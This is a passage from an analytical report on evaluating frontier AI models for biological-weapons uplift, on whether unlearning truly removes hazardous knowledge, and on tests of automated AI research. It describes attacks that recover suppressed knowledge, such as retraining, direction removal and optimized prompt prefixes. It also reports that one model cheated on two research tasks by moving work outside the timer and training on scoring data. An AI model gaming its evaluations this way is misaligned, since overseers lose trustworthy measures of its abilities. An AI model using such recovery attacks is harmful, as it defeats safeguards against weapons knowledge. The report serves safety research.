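Average scores on this test look more alarming. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio compared models with 13 experts, who averaged 0.22. Every model they could test did better than the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how capable they are. If the grader accepts designs that would fail in a laboratory, comparing models with experts doesn't correct for that, because the experts' designs went through the same checks.

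#### Sequence design

To test models against the threshold on new weapons, Anthropic used two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an unnamed property. It must predict the measurements for other sequences and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 of the best American specialists in machine learning for biology. They had two to three hours, and each model had a two-hour limit and eight attempts.

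Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's first threshold, the 75th percentile of the human participants, in both prediction and design. Its average stayed below the second threshold, the best human result, though one of its eight prediction attempts beat every participant. The other task, which has no human baseline, is to judge which altered shells of a harmless virus would still assemble. Without specialized tools, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple use of an existing protein model, which was Anthropic's threshold for this task.

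Dyno never published the sequences or the aims, so memorized answers can't explain these results. The tasks measure an early step in designing something new, and Anthropic considers success on them a necessary but insufficient sign of the wider ability. The tasks may also be approaching saturation. Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has reported two additional measures because the original ones had become worse at distinguishing recent models.

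#### Expert judgment

Anthropic then had experts work with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Red teamers found it very good at reviewing literature and planning logistics, but it rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.

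The model was also badly calibrated. It gave guesses as firm figures, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and understated practical obstacles until a user challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it usually caught the errors, while others kept them in their work. A novice would therefore probably benefit less from the model than an expert, even though the novice has more to learn.

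A separate exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model contributed, but it suggests a model can make up for much of the expertise a generalist lacks.

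#### Why automated tests were not enough

Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding how dangerous a model of this class is. The tests are short tasks that the company set up to bring out particular skills. They may miss a general improvement that speeds up all biological research, or weaknesses that appear only in long, open-ended work. Mythos 5.1 passed at least one mark on every automated test except DNA screening, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold for new weapons, citing the model's weak ideas, its poor strategic judgment and the errors that red teamers found.

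This reasoning is sound, but the all-clear then depends on a few people and on the version of the model they used. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower, even though its automated results improved modestly. One possible explanation is a Goodhart effect. Another is that the red teamers used an earlier helpful-only version, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects were more pronounced. The company can't separate these explanations without repeating the exercise on the final model. Better prompts and tools partly corrected some of the weaknesses, but not the lack of ideas.

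There is even less evidence on chemical weapons, since all of the automated tests in this assessment concern biology. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its help at 0. With so few reviewers and such different ratings, the average would be a poor measure of the threat.

### Trials on paper and on screen

In an uplift trial, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with models or with the internet alone. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts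 on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The novices' tasks came from benchmarks on which models already did well, including the VCT, so a novice could improve a great deal by copying the model's answer. Models working alone often beat the novices using them. The result shows that novices can extract much of a model's knowledge, but not whether they could apply it in a laboratory.

In Anthropic's own trial, published in April 2026, biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, against 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the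 threshold for notable capability was below 1.8 errors.

The participants may have added little to this result, since Mythos Preview working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 critical errors over five runs. The groups were also too small for fine comparisons. In an earlier trial, participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those with the newer Opus 4.6, though the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

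### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a research organization, ran the 153-person laboratory study mentioned earlier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

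Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together simulated the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a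 planned analysis would be.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought before the trial that models were equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds. A non-significant result would occur about 95% of the time if models had no effect and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds, so it would lower that person's estimate of the chance of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the alternative to no effect were a tripling, the estimate would fall from 50% to 22%.

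Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* accordingly claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is still useful for judging the threat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial of this kind found a fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models very unlikely.

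The trial could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers can do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting notice. But participants could not study between sessions, and they had only eight weeks, less time than a determined attacker would have.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differed

People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the view that the main obstacle is manual skill, which people learn by watching and practising. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) at SecureBio argue that this obstacle is weaker than it looks. They say basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, while the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the untrained participants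 without models learned to grow cells, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

A later analysis shows that bad advice was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a planning step that required only a computer, where models should have been most useful. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with models as getting this step right, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a plan that could have worked, and the success rate in that group was 41%.

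The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates how well the others would have done with good advice. But the finding changes how the gap should be interpreted, because the models did well on published biology questions and still misled novices on a written problem. Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts, whereas novices often leave out something important, and the models of 2025 responded poorly to such prompts. Evaluators could measure this part of the gap cheaply by giving new models the questions that novices wrote.

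Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the trial's result applies to current models. Anthropic's protocol trial is some evidence that it does apply, because even biologists with PhDs who used Mythos Preview made more than twice as many critical errors as the company's threshold allowed. But participants in that trial had no chance to learn from a failed experiment.

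Such feedback can make a large difference. In the ABC-Bench study, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The first versions often contained programming errors, and a person passed the error messages back to the model. All three experiments then succeeded, a higher success rate than in simulation, where the model didn't always check its own work. The automated test underestimated what the model could do in a laboratory here, though joining harmless DNA with a standard kit is a single routine step.

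Laboratory trials will keep lagging behind models unless the trials become much faster. Active Site's results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December the newest models in the trial were more than 15 months old. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, but took a team of four more than a year, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. Ho and Berg suggested running in-depth studies about every six months. At Active Site's pace, a developer on that schedule would have to start each trial before the previous one had finished, and the results would still describe models that customers had largely stopped using.

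## Lowering hazardous-knowledge scores without removing the knowledge

Most training raises a model's score on the public biology tests, but researchers have also tried to lower scores on one of them, WMDP, hoping to make models safer. They can now lower a knowledgeable model's score almost to what it would get by guessing, but much of the knowledge often stays in the model. Lowering scores this way causes evaluators to miss dangerous models.

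### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions leave out the most sensitive details and ask about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of them. An early version had 4,157 questions. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public set, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

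To check that such questions are a fair substitute, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge.

Li and colleagues built WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. This assumes that the score is low because the knowledge is missing.

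Using WMDP to test unlearning undermines this assumption because it makes a low score the goal. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so researchers try to lower a model's WMDP score to about 25% while keeping its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, nearly unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares unlearning methods this way.

### How RMU lowers the score

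The best-known method is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers build on. RMU retrains a few of the earlier layers so that these representations become useless on the chosen topics and stay the same on everything else.

The researcher first collects two sets of text. The forget set covers the hazardous topic, for instance the biology papers behind the WMDP questions, and the retain set contains harmless text such as Wikipedia articles. The researcher also keeps an unchanged copy of the model and picks a random direction, *u*. Training then minimizes a loss with two parts:

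total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens *t* in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* in the retain set

Here *h*(*t*) is the representation of a token in the model under training, *h*₀(*t*) is its representation in the unchanged copy, and the double bars denote the distance between two representations. The number *c* sets the size of the random target, and α sets the weight given to preserving the rest. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the same two terms.

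The forget loss trains the model to represent every token of hazardous text with nearly the same meaningless vector. The later layers then receive almost the same input for any question that mentions a dangerous virus, so the model can do little better than guess. The retain loss preserves the model's ability to answer harmless questions, such as one about the French Revolution.

CUT, the first version of Li and colleagues' method, used a direction computed from prompts that describe a novice and an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU fell sharply. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because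 they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

Li and colleagues offered two signs that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representations could recover the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards also failed after 2,500 steps on the altered version of the larger Yi-34B, though it had needed fewer than 50 on the original. But they changed the weights of only three layers, so any knowledge stored in the other layers was still there. The two checks may have missed it only because the scrambled representations made it inaccessible to them.

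### Evidence that the knowledge survives

A model can score near chance on a hazardous-knowledge test without having any knowledge removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting the model's representations while it ran. The model's MMLU score dropped by less than one point. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so switching off the redirection restores the original model.

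When a method does change the weights, researchers have to test whether the knowledge is still there. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with RMU and another with NPO, a method that trains a model away from hazardous answers. The third was trained only to refuse questions on the same topics, using a standard technique called DPO. They counted the option each model rated most probable as its answer, so that a refusal would not hide an answer. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

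| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After further training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With certain internal directions removed, weights unchanged | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| With an optimized text placed before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Refusal training produced the lowest score of the three methods, though it isn't meant to remove knowledge. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or learned not to use it.

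The ten examples almost certainly didn't teach the model the answers, because they came from the retain set, which by design does not contain the tested knowledge. The next row of the table is stronger evidence. Removing one direction per layer restored the RMU model's full score. A single direction in each layer can't hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

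Putting the optimized text before the prompt recovered the RMU model's multiple-choice score and its ability to hold a conversation, but its written answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. Multiple-choice accuracy may therefore overstate how much help an attacker would get back.

More recent experiments have found the same weakness. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 26%, but retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%, close to the untreated model's score. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found none that prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, which set the size of each training step. A method can therefore look robust because its developers tested it at a learning rate that doesn't restore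 the knowledge, when an attacker would soon try others.

Retraining can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on three open models, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most knowledge to return afterward. Choosing the method with the lowest score may therefore favor methods that hide knowledge instead of removing it.

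### Telling recovery from new learning

If a model's score rises after someone trains it on hazardous biology, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the material again from the new text. The difference matters for safety because an attacker must already have the dangerous information to teach it to the model, but not to recover knowledge the model still has.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates them. They start from a strict definition. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the model's weights after its original training, and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

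*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody who examined the unlearned weights could tell which answer the model had once learned.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with held-out facts. They take a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrain the model on 628 of the facts and test it on the other 157. Learning when an organization was founded doesn't help with guessing the date of an unrelated battle, so if the model now gets the 157 right, those facts must have been stored in it all along, and the retraining only undid a general suppression of that kind of fact.

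They measure the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining

On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU. This held for historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. That is 79% of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the information would still be there.

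The test needs a control because retraining alone might improve a model's guesses. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays that a model had never seen, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that small difference probably comes from choosing the best of many runs on only 157 questions.

When the researchers taught a model the invented birthdays through brief extra training and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. This makes the high rates elsewhere more credible, because the test doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. It also means that researchers who evaluate a method by inserting artificial facts and then removing them will tend to overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

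A failure to recover the facts would not prove that they are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not recover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks improves performance on the rest. This limitation is serious for hacking, which depends more on skill than on isolated facts.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that retraining on one WMDP subject also restored knowledge in the other. Biology papers can't have taught a model to hack, so the hacking knowledge was probably still in the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning treatment had damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised its hazardous-knowledge score by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%. The retraining had partly repaired the whole model,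 so the 17-point gain was weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge in particular had survived.

### How multiple-choice shortcuts distort the score

A model can often answer a WMDP question without knowing any hazardous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three capable models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently. The highest scorer's training data ended before WMDP came out, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation.

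These shortcuts inflate the scores of ignorant models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on text from which they had filtered out hazardous biology, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text:

| Training data | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
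| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The models that had hardly seen the material still scored about 40% on the full test, while RMU models score about 30%. Ranking models by the usual measure would therefore make a model that still has the knowledge look more ignorant than one that never learned it. A score near 25% is a little suspicious, because a model that lacks the knowledge but otherwise works normally should do better by using shortcuts. Such a low score suggests that the treatment disrupted the model's ability to take the test at all.

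The experiments on training for the test task showed that a model can also score too low because it isn't used to the format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on nearly 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

Shortcuts also complicate the relearning results. In the experiments by Łucki and colleagues, two of the attacks brought the NPO model back to only 45% or 46%, no better than choosing the longest option. The model might have recovered test-taking skill but no biology. The RMU model's 62% to 65% is much harder to explain this way, and so are Deeb and Roger's results on dates, because years look too alike to give much hint of the right answer.

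O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models documents containing deliberately false biology. This often raised the models' WMDP scores, presumably because the documents taught them enough vocabulary to exploit shortcuts. A better measure leaves the answer options out of the prompt and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance in that format.

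### Distillation after unlearning

Better behavioral tests would not fully solve the problem, because two models can behave identically and still differ in what they could quickly relearn. Lee, Foote and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using small models of 100 million parameters. One model had learned English and Korean, and another only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

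They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Training a new model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. The new model picks up the original's behavior without most of the knowledge that the original only suppresses.

This suggests that developers could make ordinary unlearning harder to undo by suppressing the knowledge first and then distilling the resulting model into a new one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Korean and on arithmetic, the new models resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to models that had never seen the material.

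Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (no trace of the old weights). This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. More damage gave more resistance and cost more to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect data filtering for 60% to 80% of the computation.

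The results on WMDP were weaker. The method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the small scale of the repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer could use much more, but these experiments don't show how well that would work on a leading model.

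Other researchers are trying to make unlearning harder to reverse. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* kept Zephyr-7B's score at 36% after retraining on 60 examples, compared with 63% for NPO alone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's held-out facts and compares methods that scored the same before retraining. Retraining consistently recovered less when the paper's technique was added to an existing method. These are improvements, although retraining on 60 examples is a very small attack.

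### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of the main training documents. A more selective version had a classifier review those documents before removing any. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training and did not lower the models' scores on general tests.

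The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which any business might do for innocent reasons, left the filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores unchanged. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a treatment that scrambles representations on hazardous topics much as RMU does.

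The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, whereas OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect finding good training text to be harder, since the attacker would have to collect the information that the filter removed. Nobody has measured how hard that is in practice. Their unfiltered model was also weak, scoring just above 50% on WMDP, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out.

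Filtering training data may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a dangerous passage. They used medicine as a safe substitute for weapons knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed one 7,000th of the training computation to match their largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text, and about one 30th to match the document-filtered one. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models.

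The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were ten times as resistant to retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method, and they could still be trained to refuse medical questions. All the models tested were much smaller than commercial models, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

It is less clear how well filtering lasts in models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers retrained Evo 2, a model of DNA, on the viral genomes its developers had excluded. This improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so the result doesn't show how much the filtering had achieved. The paper also describes an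 alternative in which developers confine the hazardous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. They could then offer the complete model to trusted users. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the data they would otherwise exclude to make a model harder to retrain.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well commercial filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result.

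### When the model can look information up

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence of what an AI agent can do when it can search the web, even if the developer actually kept the knowledge out of the model.

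Circuit breaking helped here by stopping models from answering even when the abstract contained the answer. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without a model, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for facts that are easy to find and understand. However, they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the experiment measured reading comprehension. It did not show whether a filtered model could combine many papers or diagnose a failed experiment, which are the abilities that would help a novice most.

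### What should accompany a low score

A model's score before unlearning is the most direct evidence of its hazardous knowledge. Evaluators already test helpful-only models so that refusals don't hide ability, and they should test models before unlearning for the same reason. The score after unlearning should count as a safeguard test, unless the developer can show that the knowledge is gone.

To show that the knowledge was removed, the developer would need a better reference point than the 25% expected from guessing. The natural choice is a similar model trained without the hazardous material and tested on questions that can't be answered through shortcuts, with the answer options hidden. The developer would then retrain both models on some of the facts, using many different training settings, and test them on the rest. If the unlearned model recovered no more than the comparison model,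 and its general ability stayed intact throughout, removal would be the most likely explanation. A developer who filtered the training data could run the same comparison against an unfiltered model. For any model that will have search tools, the evaluator would also have to repeat the test with relevant documents supplied.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models that users can reach only through the developer. Those users can't change the weights, but the optimized text in Łucki and colleagues' experiments worked through the prompt alone. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to recover the knowledge, and a score near chance is no reason to expect the retraining to fail.

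## Tests of automated AI research

Tests of automated AI research can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in new models, because these models no longer score low on them. This is a simpler problem than unlearning, which can make a low score misleading. The clearest documented case is Anthropic's suite of research tasks, which the company could once use to rule out such capabilities but no longer can.

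These tests are meant to warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Under the policy Anthropic had in April 2026, a model reached the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic has since revised the wording but kept both conditions.

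### Research tasks measured in human hours

The suite gave a model bounded research problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. Anthropic reasoned that a model that failed them lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research substantially. For most tasks, Anthropic based the thresholds on how long a skilled person would need to get the same result. The table gives the scores that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview.

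| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on an AI chip | 252× | 190× | 399× | 4× = 1 hour, 200× = 8 hours, 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | over 4× = 4 to 8 hours |
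| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | over 12 = 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler for a new language (tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Mythos Preview passed two of the three marks set at 40 hours of work and all of the lower ones. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". Anthropic published the scores only to compare models, and left out the tasks with a maximum score because they no longer distinguished recent models from one another.

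Mythos Preview scored 77% on the compiler task, well short of the 90% mark, although Anthropic wrote that it exceeded the top human marks on every task. If automating research required 40 hours' worth of skill at writing compilers, this one failure would have been enough to rule out that the model could do it. Anthropic didn't make that argument, presumably because a model could greatly speed up research without that skill.

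The kernel scores show that the rule-out had already become fragile. Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour mark with the standard tools, but reached 427× with an experimental set, far above the 40-hour mark. That was also higher than Mythos Preview's score with the standard tools, so better elicitation made more difference here than a new generation of model.

The second suite consists of small versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Its designer chose 0.6 as the score equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.5 had already passed that score. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet perform at that level. This was consistent with using the suite only to rule out that ability, but it meant that Anthropic needed evidence other than the tests to support its conclusion.

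Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the language-model training task, it moved the real work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only a lookup. In the forecasting task, it found the data used for scoring and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked every run that produced a top score.

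Anthropic did not run the suite on Mythos 5.1, released in September. It said that recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of the tasks, so the results no longer significantly affected its decisions. The open-ended tasks could still have shown whether Mythos 5.1 was better than its predecessors at the same work, so Anthropic gave up using the suite to compare models as well as to rule out dangerous capabilities.

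### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on the model's tools would more likely than not make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

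METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The lowest answer on the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

The survey's title referred to the safety level under discussion, and the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to give low answers. After its own trials of AI tools, it also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them.

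Five of the 16 originally gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But this procedure can correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question.

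METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate massively. So an employee could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher, even if the model was close to causing the harm Anthropic feared.

Anthropic answered some of these points in private. It gave METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered this evidence meaningful but still insufficient. Anthropic also disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". Its report had counted this missing answer as a "no", which METR's original review listed among the significant problems. METR then wrote an updated version that dropped this objection,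 because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but kept its main criticism.

METR based its own reassuring conclusion on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's public record. Customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Such evidence can't exist before a model is released. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it allowed publication and redacted nothing.

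Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered these numbers but didn't hold one. Before any follow-up, about 30% of respondents gave a worrying answer about each model, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. The samples are tiny, but the results barely changed despite such a leap, so the survey is unlikely to give much warning of the next one.

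### The judgment of daily users

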